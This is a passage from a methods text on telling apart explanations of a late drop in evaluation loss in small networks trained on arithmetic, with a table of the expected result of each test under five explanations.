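No single test separates all the explanations of a late fall, but several together can. Comparing losses and accuracies, and rescaling the logits, require only saved checkpoints, so these tests should come first. Using a new split or planting wrong labels requires new training runs. Leave-one-out scores may require hundreds of runs, and removing circuits requires some idea of how the network computes its answers.

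Temperature rescaling needs held-out data. If a network gets every training example right, lowering the temperature always reduces training loss, so the training set can't be used to choose a sensible value. Researchers should choose a separate temperature for each checkpoint on one part of the held-out data and measure the loss on another part.

A structured split should keep the number of distinct facts in the training set as close as possible to the original. Otherwise, the late fall in evaluation loss may be absent simply because the network had too little to learn from.

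Planted wrong labels should be few, because many can prevent generalisation or produce double descent. Planted labels can also reveal leakage. If the training set contains the planted label 2 + 4 = 3 and the network answers 3 to the withheld question 4 + 2, it has probably copied the answer from 2 + 4.

Leave-one-out scores need particular care when the training set is near the smallest size that allows generalisation. Feldman and Zhang's method trains each network on a random 70% of the data. If the data were half of the addition table, each network would train on 35% of the table, less than the 40% from which Tian and colleagues' network failed to generalise fully. Leaving out only 5% of the training set would keep 47.5% of the table. With 1,200 networks trained this way, each equation would be missing from the training sets of about 60, and its score would have a standard error of at most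 0.07.

Removing a suspected rule circuit is most informative when compared with removing an equally large but unrelated part. If the circuit is unknown, researchers can refit the output layer on the training data, but a poor result doesn't prove that the features are missing. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's main transformer runs, on arithmetic modulo 113, the refitted layer reached 50% evaluation accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network. When restricted to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, it reached that accuracy 700 updates before the network.

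The table shows the typical result of each test under five explanations. "Switched to a rule" means the network also dropped its stored answers, and "near-copies" includes mirror images. More than one explanation may apply to the same network.

| Test | Switched to a rule | Converged slowly | Recalibrated | Kept both rule and memory | Benefited from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses on a logarithmic scale | Evaluation loss falls far below the level of guessing | Evaluation loss usually falls steadily from early on | Evaluation loss falls while training loss often rises | Evaluation loss falls far while training loss stays near zero | No distinctive pattern |
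| Accuracy beside loss | Rises from near chance to near 100% | Rises late, after a long fall in loss | Hardly changes | Rises on withheld examples and stays high on training examples | Rises mainly on examples with near-copies in the training set |
| Temperature rescaling | Late fall remains | Late fall remains | Late fall disappears | Late fall remains | Late fall remains |
| Deduplicated or structured split | Late fall remains if the data suffice | Late fall remains if the data suffice | Late fall remains | Late fall remains if the data suffice | Late fall shrinks or disappears |
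| Planted wrong labels | Network stops reproducing them | No sudden change | Network gives the same answers with less confidence | Network keeps reproducing them | Withheld near-copies get the same wrong answers |
| Leave-one-out scores | Drop to near zero, even for wrong labels | Drop gradually | Stay the same | Drop to near zero for correct labels but stay high for wrong ones | Stay low unless researchers also leave out the near-copies |
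| Removing circuits | Without the rule circuit, training and withheld answers both fail | The same parts matter before and after the fall | The same parts matter before and after the fall | Without the rule circuit, withheld answers fail but the wrong labels survive | No part works well on examples without near-copies |
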